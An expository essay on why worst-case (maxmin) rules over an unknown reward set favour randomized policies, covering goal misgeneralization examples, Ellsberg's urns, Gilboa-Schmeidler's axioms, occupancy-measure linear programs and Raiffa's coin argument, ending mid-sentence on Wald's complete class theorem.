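# Randomized policies as hedges when the true reward is unknown

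## Rewards known only up to a set, and the worst-case rule

A randomized policy assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation, and the agent chooses at random according to those probabilities. Game theorists have long recommended such policies against opponents who would exploit a predictable player, but randomizing can also help when there is no opponent. Suppose an agent knows only that the true reward function is one of several candidates, has no probabilities for them, and judges each policy by how it would do under the candidate least favourable to that policy. Such an agent usually does best by mixing its actions, which hedges against its uncertainty about the reward.

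Economists and philosophers have disagreed about the value of this hedge since 1961. That year, Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described a common dislike of bets with unknown odds, and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that tossing a coin removes the unknown odds, and with them the reason for the dislike. Raiffa's critics hold that the coin doesn't remove the unknown odds, or does so only if the toss is timed in certain ways. The question also matters for AI systems, because their builders often cannot specify exactly what a system should pursue and can at best narrow it to a few candidates.

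### Policies, rewards and returns

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and rewards. In a maze, for example, the states are the squares where a mouse might stand and the actions are the four directions. Moving left takes the mouse one square left unless a wall is in the way.

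A reward function $r$ puts a number on each step: $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing. A deterministic policy fixes one action in each situation, and a stochastic policy gives probabilities over the actions. To score a policy, one adds up the rewards it collects, shrinking later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and takes the average:

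$$R(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The expected return averages over the randomness in the transitions and in the agent's own choices, but it takes the reward function as given. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 in every period adds up to 10.

There is a second way to write the same number. Let $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ be how often, with discounting, the policy is expected to visit state $s$ and take action $a$ there. These are the policy's state-action frequencies, and the return is the sum of frequency times reward:

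$$R(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The frequencies depend on the policy and the maze, not on the reward. So one can compute them once for each policy and then use them to evaluate that policy under any number of reward functions.

### How one lesson extends in two ways

Training can leave it unclear which of several reward functions is the true one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes, then tested it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Yellow and diagonal had always occurred together in training, so the agent's experience could not settle whether the reward was for colour or shape. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem). If the designers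 had wanted it to seek lines, it was competently pursuing the wrong goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations, but radically different behaviour in some new ones. In its example, a mouse should go to the cheese but instead goes to the corner where the cheese usually was. Ordinary training aims for a high average return, and if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare, going to the corner barely lowers that average.

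More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues also worked with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin at the right-hand end of a level. When the coin was always there in training, the agent learned to go right and mostly ignored the coin once they moved it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem. But this only works for an ambiguity that somebody has noticed in advance, and a designer who varies the coin's position may not think to vary its colour.

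The alternative is to let the agent keep both readings. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right, then let it explore 50 new levels without any reward information. From the differences it observed, their algorithm produced two hypotheses, which corresponded to "get to the right" and "get the coin". They then tested four agents on new levels with the coin placed at random:

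| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, no learning | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Maximizes the average of the two hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Learns from a human which hypothesis is right | 71.70% |

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked, owns the algorithm, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. Still, the algorithm is a working example of an agent with a reward set, a collection of reward functions that it treats as possibly true.

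The set-up also assumes that the agent never sees its reward after training. A small example from Grand-Clément shows how much this matters. There is one state and two actions, and the true reward is 1 for one action and 0 for the other, but the agent does not know which. If it could see its reward, it would try an action at random, then stick with it or switch. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that is worth 9.5 out of a possible 10, while an agent that never sees its reward can guarantee only 5. Most of the difficulty with a reward set would go away if the agent could observe its reward, but an agent in an unfamiliar maze can't do so when nobody is there to give it one.

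### Risk and ambiguity

Armstrong and his co-authors call their third agent "prudent". It averages its two hypotheses, which in effect gives each a probability of one half. This does little harm in CoinRun, because an agent can often collect the coin and still go right. In the maze with the gem and the line, the two hypotheses conflict, so the weights matter, and they came from counting hypotheses. Had the algorithm produced three hypotheses, two of them slight variants of "go right", an equal average would have put two thirds of the weight on going right, with no new evidence about what the designers wanted.

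The economist Frank Knight separated risk, where one can put numbers on the chances, from uncertainty, where one cannot. By the 1950s many theorists thought this distinction made no difference to behaviour. Leonard Savage had proposed axioms for reasonable choice and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as though they attached a probability to every event. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, is roughly that if two bets pay the same amount when some event occurs, the size of that payment should not affect the choice between them.

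Ellsberg's counterexample uses two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. The first has exactly 50 of each colour. The second has an unknown number of red balls, anywhere from 0 to 100. A person names a colour and draws one ball, winning $100 if it matches and nothing otherwise. Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. But most would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they also prefer the known urn when betting on black.

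No single probability fits both choices. Let $p$ be the probability that such a person attaches to drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red means $0.5 > p$, and preferring it for black means $0.5 > 1 - p$. Adding these gives $1 > 1$, a contradiction. An ordinary dislike of gambling does not explain the pattern either, since all four bets have the same two prizes and differ only in the chances.

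Ellsberg collected these answers informally ("under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", he wrote), so they show what thoughtful people told him but give no reliable rate for the population. When he pointed out the conflict with the axioms, some people corrected themselves. A number of others, who understood the axioms well, kept their choices, including Savage the last time Ellsberg tried him. Many would still choose the known urn for a bet on red if it held only 49 red balls, so they were willing to give something up for known odds. Letting them first draw two or four balls from the unknown urn, half of them red, reduced their reluctance to bet on it somewhat but did not remove it.

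Ellsberg called this troublesome quality "ambiguity". In later usage, ambiguity is uncertainty to which a person attaches no single probability, and ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds when no single probability can explain that preference. Ellsberg noted in a footnote that someone free to pick the colour might flip a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn. Raiffa turned this idea into an objection.

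### The maxmin rule

If people who favour the known urn are not maximizing expected utility, they cannot simply be judging each bet by its worst outcome either. As Ellsberg noted of a similar example, every bet has the same worst outcome, which is drawing the wrong ball and winning nothing. Someone who cared only about worst outcomes would be indifferent among all four bets.

The answer that economists came to use takes the worst case over probabilities instead. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in a journal in 1989, propose that a person with too little information to settle on one probability distribution considers a whole set of them, $C$, and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set:

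$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

Here $f$ is the bet and $u$ is the person's utility for its prizes. Suppose the person thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, and set the utility of winning to 1 and of losing to 0. A bet on red from that urn is then worth 0.4, because the worst distribution in the set has 40 red balls. A bet on black is also worth 0.4, because the worst distribution for that bet has 60 red balls. Either bet from the known urn is worth 0.5, so the person prefers the known urn for both colours. For a bet on red, the person would still prefer the known urn if it had 49 red balls, or even 41. At 40 the person would be indifferent, and below 40 they would prefer the unknown urn. Ellsberg described this behaviour, including the switch, which he expected once the known odds became bad enough.

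Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person whose preferences meet a short list of conditions must be choosing in this way, for some set $C$. Most of the conditions are routine, but two are distinctive. Certainty-independence means that mixing two bets in the same proportion with a sure thing never reverses the preference between them. The stronger condition in Savage's tradition allows any third bet in place of the sure thing, and Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened it because it leaves no room for hedging. Uncertainty aversion means that someone indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. This condition comes close to assuming that mixing is sensible, so the theorem does little to settle whether it is. The theorem shows that a taste for mixtures, along with some milder conditions, amounts to taking the worst case over a set of probabilities.

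For an agent with a reward set $\mathcal{R}$, the corresponding rule is to choose the policy whose lowest expected return over the set is highest:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; R(\pi, r)$$

The maxmin rule for rewards contains no probabilities, but it is a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, in which each candidate reward is a possible state of the world and the agent cannot rule out any probability distribution over the candidates. A policy is then a bet whose payoff is $R(\pi, r_1)$ if the first reward is the true one, $R(\pi, r_2)$ if the second is, and so on. Let $C$ contain every distribution over the candidates. For any $P$ in $C$, the policy's expected payoff is a weighted average of these returns, so it is never lower than the smallest of them. The distribution that puts all its weight on the reward with the lowest return attains that minimum. The minimum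 over distributions therefore equals the minimum over rewards, so the two rules give every policy the same value.

That last condition is strong. Ellsberg thought that complete ignorance was rare or nonexistent, and that a sensible person would give the worst case some weight alongside a best estimate. An agent that knows a little more, for instance that $r_1$ has a probability of at least 0.3, can keep the rule and shrink the set. The rule also assumes that a return of 0.4 under one reward is as good as 0.4 under another, which a reward function doesn't guarantee.

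Minimax regret, which Savage discussed, is closely related to the worst-case rule. For each candidate reward, a policy's regret is the best return any policy could have achieved minus the return that policy achieves. The rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Gilboa and Schmeidler state explicitly that their theorem concerns the worst payoff, not regret.

### Three actions and a coin

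Suppose the earlier maze holds the yellow gem, the red diagonal line and an orange zigzag, which Langosco and colleagues did not include. The agent may touch one object, which ends the episode. The reward function $r_1$ rewards touching yellow things, and $r_2$ rewards touching diagonal lines. The zigzag is yellowish and line-like enough to earn 0.4 under either. Action A is touching the gem, B the red line and C the zigzag.

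| Choice | Return under $r_1$ | Return under $r_2$ | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C has the best worst case of the deterministic choices, since it is worth 0.4 under either reward. The coin has an expected return of 0.5 under either reward, because the agent has an even chance of touching the right thing whether $r_1$ or $r_2$ is true. The coin therefore beats C by 0.1 under the maxmin rule, and it also wins under minimax regret.

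The coin has this advantage only if the agent has no probability for $r_1$. If the agent assigned $r_1$ probability $q$, A would be worth $q$, B would be worth $1 - q$, and the coin would still be worth 0.5. That is never more than the better of A and B, so the agent would have no use for the coin except to break a tie. Worst-case rules in general tend to favour mixtures because they average over the coin but take the minimum over the rewards.

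An investor who splits her money equally between two shares still has the other half if one share collapses. The agent that flips a coin between A and B, however, ends up at either the gem or the red line, with a return of 1 or 0 and never 0.5. Once the coin has landed, the worst case of the chosen action is 0, which is lower than the 0.4 that the zigzag guarantees. This raises the question of whether the agent can count on the 0.5, or whether it is only the average of two bets that the agent would have refused if offered one at a time.

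## The case for randomizing: worst-case optimal policies mix actions

Advocates of randomizing answer that the agent can count on the 0.5. The maxmin rule ranks policies before the agent acts, and it scores each one by an expected return, which already averages over chance events in the world. If a slippery floor sends the mouse the wrong way one time in ten, that outcome gets a weight of one tenth. A coin that the agent tosses also has known odds, so on this view the return of 0 after an unlucky toss should be averaged in the same way. The worst case applies only to the reward function, because only its odds are unknown.

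Under this worst-case criterion, the best policy is generally stochastic, both in the choice between a gem and a line and in mazes with thousands of states. Grand-Clément proves the results behind this claim for any problem with finitely many states and actions, using the fact that a policy's return is linear in its state-action frequencies.

### Why one known reward needs no coin

If the agent knew its reward function, it could do without coins, because some deterministic policy would be optimal. The frequencies show why. The discounted time that an agent spends in a state must equal its chance of starting there plus the discounted flow arriving from all states. For every state $s'$,

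$$\sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a)$$

Here $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of all non-negative $\mu$ that satisfy these equations. Every policy's frequencies lie in $\mathcal{Q}$. In the other direction, every point of $\mathcal{Q}$ gives back a stationary policy, meaning one that looks only at the current state:

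$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}$$

In a state that the agent never visits, the formula would divide by zero, and any choice will do.

$\mathcal{Q}$ is a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Its corners are the frequencies of the stationary deterministic policies. The return under a single reward is linear on $\mathcal{Q}$, so it reaches its maximum at some corner. An agent with one known reward therefore never needs to randomize.

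### Why a reward set often does

With a reward set, the agent maximizes the lowest of several linear functions:

$$f(\mu) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

Take two policies with frequencies $\mu$ and $\mu'$, and mix them half and half. Under each reward the mixture earns exactly the average of what the two policies earn. If both policies do worst under the same reward, the mixture's worst return is just the average of theirs. If they do worst under different rewards, each one's better return makes up for part of the other's bad one, and the mixture's worst return is higher than that average. The same holds for any weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so $f$ is concave:

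$$f(\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\mu') \;\ge\; \lambda f(\mu) + (1-\lambda) f(\mu')$$

A concave function can peak anywhere in the solid, including well away from the corners.

The simplest case is Grand-Clément's Example 4.1, the earlier problem with one state and two actions, each of them right under one reward. Let $x$ be the probability of the first action. The two returns are $x/(1-\gamma)$ and $(1-x)/(1-\gamma)$, and the worst case is

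$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\min\{x,\, 1-x\}$$

The guarantee is highest at $x = 1/2$ and falls linearly on either side. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its maximum is the 5 mentioned earlier, while an 80–20 split guarantees only 2.

In a larger problem, one has to average the frequencies, because averaging the action probabilities state by state can give the wrong answer. Suppose the mouse must turn left at a first junction to reach a second one, and then turn right to get the cheese. One policy turns left and then right. Another would turn right at the first junction and left at the second, so it never gets the cheese. A half-and-half mixture of the two should get the cheese half the time. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy that turns left or right with equal probability at each junction, so it gets the cheese only a quarter of the time. Averaging their frequencies gives a policy that does the same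 at the first junction but always turns right at the second, because only the first policy ever reaches it. This policy gets the cheese half the time.

The same conversion proves Grand-Clément's Proposition 4.1, which states that if the reward set is compact (closed and bounded, as every finite set is), some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, including those that depend on every past state and action. Any such policy has frequencies in $\mathcal{Q}$, and some stationary policy has the same frequencies and therefore the same return under every reward. This holds provided that the policy's memory contains no record of the rewards themselves.

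The best stationary policy can depend on where the agent expects to start. In another of his examples there are two states, only the first step counts, and the rewards depend on an unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1. In the first state one action gives $1-t$ and the other always gives $-1$. In the second state a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives $2t-1$. An agent that is sure to start in the second state should choose the safe action, since the risky one might give $-1$. An agent that is equally likely to start in either state should take the first action in the first state and toss a fair coin to choose its action in the second. The risky action then acts as insurance, because it gives the most when $t$ is high, which is when the first state gives the least. Tossing the coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.25, whereas always choosing the safe action guarantees only 0, because $t$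 could be 1, and always choosing the risky one also guarantees only 0, because $t$ could be 0.

### Finding the best mixture

With $K$ candidate rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the best worst case is the solution of a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximize}\quad & t \\ \text{subject to}\quad & t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, K, \\ & \mu \in \mathcal{Q} \end{aligned}$$

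The variable $t$ is the guaranteed return. Each of the $K$ constraints requires the return under one candidate to be at least $t$, and the program maximizes $t$ subject to these constraints.

In the three-action example the first touch ends the episode, so the frequencies are simply the probabilities $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$, which add up to 1. The two reward constraints are

$$t \le \mu_A + 0.4\,\mu_C, \qquad t \le \mu_B + 0.4\,\mu_C$$

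Adding them gives

$$2t \;\le\; \mu_A + \mu_B + 0.8\,\mu_C \;=\; 1 - 0.2\,\mu_C$$

So $t$ cannot exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 only when $\mu_C = 0$ and $\mu_A = \mu_B = 1/2$, so the unique best policy is to choose between the gem and the red line by flipping a fair coin. Shifting probability to the zigzag lowers the agent's guarantee by at least 0.01 for every ten percentage points shifted.

Now suppose the zigzag gives a reward of 0.6 under both candidate rewards. The same addition gives $2t \le 1 + 0.2\,\mu_C$, so the upper bound on $t$ rises with $\mu_C$ and reaches 0.6 when the agent always touches the zigzag. Tossing a coin between A and B would lower the worst-case expected reward by 0.1, to 0.5. If the zigzag gave exactly 0.5, C and the coin toss would tie. A single action that does well enough under every candidate reward is therefore better than randomizing between actions that each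 do well under only one.

Randomizing helps less as the number of candidate rewards grows. Suppose there are $K$ actions and $K$ rewards, and each action has a return of 1 under its own reward and 0 under the others. Any single action guarantees only 0. Whatever probabilities the agent chooses, its expected returns under the $K$ rewards add up to 1, so the lowest is at most $1/K$, and choosing uniformly at random achieves this. The guarantee is 1/2 with two candidates but only 1/50 with fifty. With more candidates, a compromise action is also more likely to beat the mixture. With three, for example, the uniform mixture guarantees only 1/3, so an action with a return of 0.4 under all three rewards would be better.

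Finding the best policy is much easier when only the rewards are uncertain. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) describes the worst case as a game against an imagined opponent, Nature, who picks the unknown quantities to minimize the agent's return. In the version closest to a fixed but unknown reward, Nature sees the policy and picks once, and the agent cannot observe the choice or react to it. The paper also assumes that the quantities depart from their best estimates in only a limited number of states. If the transition probabilities can be uncertain too, finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, even if the possibilities in each state form a line segment. If only the rewards are uncertain, it takes polynomial time, as long as the worst reward in each state's set is easy to find. The difference comes from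 the frequencies, because changing the reward leaves $\mathcal{Q}$ alone, whereas changing the transitions changes $\mathcal{Q}$ itself.

### The least favourable prior

There is a second way to arrive at the 0.5. Grand-Clément's Proposition 4.2 states that if the reward set is convex as well as compact, then

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} R(\pi, r) \;=\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \max_{\pi} R(\pi, r)$$

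where the maximum runs over stationary policies. On the left the agent commits to a policy and then the reward turns out as badly as possible for it. On the right the reward comes first and the agent adapts to it. One would expect the agent to do better on the right, and with just two rewards in the set it does. In the three-action example it would touch the gem under $r_1$ and the line under $r_2$, and earn 1 instead of 0.5. A set of two rewards is not convex, though. To make it convex, one adds every weighted average $q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_2$. This leaves the left side unchanged, because the return is linear in the reward and an average of two returns is never lower than the smaller one.

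With the averages included, the right side is a minimum over probability distributions on the candidate rewards. Under the reward with weight $q$, touching the gem is worth $q$, the line $1-q$, and the zigzag 0.4. The agent's best return is the largest of these three numbers, and it is smallest at $q = 1/2$, where it equals 0.5. That weight is the least favourable prior, the distribution under which the best policy earns least.

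We can check the answer with a prior that gives $r_1$ and $r_2$ probability one half each. No policy has an expected return above 0.5 under that prior, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.5 under both rewards. If the zigzag's return is 0.6, the largest of the three numbers is 0.6 for every $q$ from 0.4 to 0.6. All of these weights are least favourable, and the zigzag is a best choice under each of them. In general, a coin is unnecessary when a deterministic policy is maxmin optimal, which is true if it is the best policy under some prior and every reward with positive probability under that prior is a worst case for the policy.

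But maximizing expected return under the least favourable prior does not solve the agent's problem. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) shows this with one state and three actions that pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) under two rewards. The paper treats the rewards as goals that a system should serve fairly rather than as hypotheses about the true reward, but the mathematics is the same. The least favourable weights are one half each, and under them the first two actions tie at 1.5 a step. An ordinary algorithm that maximizes the weighted reward can return either one, and each guarantees 0. Only the even mixture of the two guarantees 1.5 a step. The "prudent" CoinRun agent, which maximized an equal average of its hypotheses, would have the same problem in a maze with a gem and a line. Even if its weights were exactly the least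 favourable ones, it could still always go for the gem.

Park and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping the choice of action spread out. If $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, the agent in their example takes each of the first two actions with probability

$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{-1/(2\alpha)}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is about 0.38, which leaves substantial probability on the compromise action. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 0.498, and it approaches one half as the bonus shrinks. The bonus adds some of this randomness, but the even split that remains in the limit is the maxmin solution.

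### How many policies the mixture needs

A large maze has very many deterministic policies, but the best mixture needs only a few of them. This can be seen by plotting each policy as a point whose $K$ coordinates are its returns under the $K$ rewards. Grand-Clément proves that when the transition probabilities are the same under all $K$ rewards, the points that policies can reach are exactly the mixtures of the points for the stationary deterministic policies. In the three-action example these are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and the reachable points fill a thin triangle. The maxmin policy has the highest lower coordinate, and its point is (0.5, 0.5), halfway along the edge between A and B. If C moves to (0.6, 0.6), it lies beyond that edge and becomes the best point.

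By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in a $K$-dimensional shape of this kind is a mixture of at most $K+1$ of its corners. The maxmin point must lie on the boundary, since otherwise the agent could increase every coordinate slightly and raise its guarantee. Each face of the boundary has at most $K-1$ dimensions, so by the same theorem the maxmin point is a mixture of at most $K$ corners. An agent with two candidate rewards therefore needs to mix at most two deterministic policies.

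This agrees with an older rule for problems where an agent maximizes one return subject to limits on others. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove a version of it for processes that end in an absorbing state. Under mild conditions, with $J$ constraints, a mixture of at most $J+1$ stationary deterministic policies is optimal. To apply the rule here, let $t^*$ be the best guarantee, and consider maximizing the return under $r_1$ while keeping the return under each of the other $K-1$ rewards at least $t^*$. Any solution is a maxmin policy, and since there are $K-1$ constraints, the rule gives one that mixes at most $K$ stationary deterministic policies. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), which deals with long-run averages, shows that the number needed depends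 on the constraints that bind at the optimum. If these span only $r$ dimensions, $r+1$ policies are enough.

The agent also needs to randomize in only a few states. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints. With $n$ states there are $n$ balance equations and $K$ reward constraints, so at most $n+K$ variables are non-zero, one of which is $t$. If the agent visits every state, each state has at least one positive frequency. That leaves at most $K-1$ for additional actions, so the agent randomizes in at most $K-1$ states. With two candidate rewards, that is at most one state, which in the insurance example above is the second.

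Policies that need little randomization have an advantage, because even researchers who derive these results see drawbacks in randomizing. Grand-Clément points out that a randomized policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to justify to practitioners, for instance when choosing treatments based on patients' conditions. Stationary deterministic policies are the easiest to carry out, and in his view the simplest for all purposes. Under the maxmin rule, the benefit that offsets this inconvenience is a better worst-case guarantee, which improves by 0.1 over the best deterministic policy in the three-action example.

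### How far the argument reaches

The argument holds for any concave rule for combining returns, including taking the minimum. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to fairness between several objectives and proves that for any concave welfare function, some stochastic policy does at least as well as every deterministic one. One such function is the generalized Gini function, which gives the most weight to whichever objective is doing worst. The result is almost automatic, since a deterministic policy is a special case of a stochastic one. The geometry is more informative because it shows that mixtures can reach fairer outcomes than any single deterministic policy.

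Randomizing can also be optimal when the uncertainty is not about rewards. In an example from *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021), a decision-maker does not know whether a patient has Covid or flu, and sees two symptoms. One appears in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and the other in 50% and 90%. The decision-maker knows these rates but nothing about how the symptoms are correlated. The three available actions yield 0, 3 and 7 if the patient has Covid, and 0, −2 and −8 respectively if the patient has flu. The best guaranteed value is 1.55, and every strategy that achieves it randomizes when neither symptom is present. If the decision-maker fixes any single action for that case, some correlation makes the value fall below 1.55.

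There are also decision rules and reward sets for which randomizing doesn't help. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) describes research that sorted measures of risk into "randomization-receptive" and "randomization-proof" ones, for problems where the probabilities are known. Expected value is randomization-proof, because the expected value of a mixture never exceeds that of the best action in it. Under worst-case rules, whether randomizing helps depends on the shape of the reward set. Grand-Clément notes that an optimal policy can be deterministic if the set is box-shaped, meaning that the reward of each action in each state can vary independently of all the others. Hedging between the gem and the line works because the two rewards are linked, so that when one action is worthless the other is not.

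### Hedging as an axiom

The economic theory makes the value of mixing an assumption about preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler model a bet as an act, which assigns to each state of the world a lottery with known odds. To mix two acts $f$ and $g$ with weight $\alpha$, one mixes their lotteries separately in each state:

$$h(s) = \alpha f(s) + (1-\alpha)\, g(s)$$

The uncertainty-aversion axiom requires that if a person is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, the mixture $h = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)g$ is at least as good as $f$ for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. In the three-action example, the states are the two candidate rewards, A is the act (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the even mixture is (0.5, 0.5), which a maxmin agent strictly prefers to either. The axiom also allows indifference, which is sometimes correct. For example, a maxmin agent gains nothing by mixing two actions that are both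 worthless under $r_2$.

The stronger independence condition, which Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened to certainty-independence, rules out any such gain. It applies to mixtures with any third act, so one can mix both $f$ and $g$ with $g$ itself. If $f$ and $g$ are equally good, the mixture of $f$ and $g$ must then be as good as $g$ mixed with $g$, which is just $g$. Certainty-independence avoids this result because it only covers mixtures with acts that do equally well whatever happens, and such acts are no use as hedges.

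They prove that these two conditions, together with the more routine ones, make the value of a sum of two payoff profiles at least the sum of their values. Since scaling a profile also scales its value, value is concave in payoff profiles, just as worst-case value is concave in the action frequencies under a reward set. They also connect their result to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 called a minimax solution reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. If the set of probabilities in their theorem is the set of distributions that a statistician considers possible, their axioms imply Wald's rule.

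The axiom also applies to Ellsberg's unknown urn, for a person who thinks that between 40% and 60% of its balls are red. Let $f$ be the bet on red and $g$ the bet on black. Exactly one of them wins whichever color is drawn, so an equal mixture always gives an even chance of \$100. The mixture is therefore worth 0.5 under every distribution in the set, as much as a bet on the known urn, while each bet on its own is worth only 0.4 in the worst case.

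## Raiffa's argument that a coin leaves no ambiguity to avoid

Gilboa and Schmeidler treat the gain from mixing two bets as part of a sensible attitude to ambiguity, but Raiffa thought it showed that the attitude was a mistake. He argued that if a person can get an even chance from the unknown urn by tossing a coin to choose between the bets, there is no reason to pay extra for the known urn.

Raiffa made the argument in a short comment in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in November 1961, in the same symposium as Ellsberg's article. According to Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, the comment's main point is that people who violate Savage's axioms need to be taught the theory. Ellsberg restated the coin argument, quoted part of it and answered it in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (2001), the doctoral thesis he finished in 1962.

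### Letting a coin name the colour

Suppose someone has already drawn a ball from the unknown urn and is hiding it. A bettor names a colour and wins $100 if the ball matches. She tosses a fair coin and names red on heads and black on tails. She then wins on heads if the ball is red and on tails if it is black, so she has an even chance of $100 whatever the urn contains.

Raiffa then argues that a person who would pay $35 to bet on a colour of her choice from the known urn should pay at least $35 to do the same with the unknown one. She can let a coin choose the colour, which gives her the same odds as a bet on the known urn. The right to choose a colour for the unknown urn must therefore be worth at least as much as that coin bet.

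Raiffa tried this on his classes at Harvard Business School and on graduate students in statistics. Most of them at first offered far more for the known urn, for example $35 against $5. He reported that after he pointed out the coin, they eventually offered as much for the unknown urn as for the known one. This is weak evidence about what people want, since the bids were hypothetical and the students' teacher was trying to talk them out of their first answers. It does suggest that many of them hadn't thought of the coin.

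The argument assumes that the bettor treats the coin's odds as known and cares only about her chances of winning each prize, not how they arise. Someone who follows the maxmin rule can accept both assumptions, because the coin bet is worth 0.5 to her under every distribution she considers possible. Raiffa also placed the draw before the toss, and his critics later argued over whether that order matters.

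### The three-colour urn

The coin argument applies to someone who may choose the colour. Raiffa had another argument for people who prefer known odds when they compare two fixed bets. It uses a different Ellsberg urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose between winning $100 on red and winning $100 on black, and then between winning $100 on "red or yellow" and winning $100 on "black or yellow".

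People very often prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Those bets have known odds of one third and two thirds. The second choice differs from the first only by adding the same payoff for a yellow ball to both bets, so Savage's sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" as well. Raiffa found the same pattern among his students, and many of them didn't want to change their answers when he showed them the conflict.

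He then offered them a choice between two tickets, each of which uses one toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | $100 on red | $100 on black or yellow |
| Ticket 2 | $100 on black | $100 on red or yellow |

A student with the usual preferences likes Ticket 1's bet better whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Raiffa concluded that she must prefer Ticket 1. But if the ball is red, Ticket 1 wins on heads and Ticket 2 wins on tails. If it is black, Ticket 1 wins on tails and Ticket 2 wins on heads. If it is yellow, both win on tails. Each ticket therefore gives an even chance of $100 whatever the colour, and there is no reason to prefer one to the other. "Something must give!" Raiffa wrote, and he thought it should be the student's original preferences.

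### Wald's theorem and choices that reveal nothing

More than fifty years later, the economist Christoph Kuzmics generalized the argument in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (2017). ("Knightian uncertainty" is another name for ambiguity.) He considers a "Waldian", a decision-maker who follows the approach of the statistician Abraham Wald. A Waldian may have preferences that no single probability can explain, but will always choose as if maximizing expected utility under some probability, even when using the minimax rule.

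The theorem behind this comes from Wald (1947), *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*. A statistician must pick a procedure without knowing the true value of some quantity, but can work out each procedure's expected loss at every possible value. A Bayes solution is a procedure with the lowest average loss under some prior distribution. Wald proved, under weak conditions, that for any other procedure, some Bayes solution has an expected loss at least as low at every possible value, so the statistician loses nothing by considering only Bayes solutions.

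For an agent with a finite reward set, one can see why from the picture used earlier, in which each policy is a point whose coordinates are its returns under the candidate rewards. With mixtures allowed, the reachable points form a convex shape. Take a policy with returns $x_1, \dots, x_K$ that no other policy beats under every reward at once. The points that are better than it in every coordinate form a convex region of their own, and a flat surface fits between that region and the shape. The tilt of the surface gives each reward a weight of zero or more. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior $p$ for which

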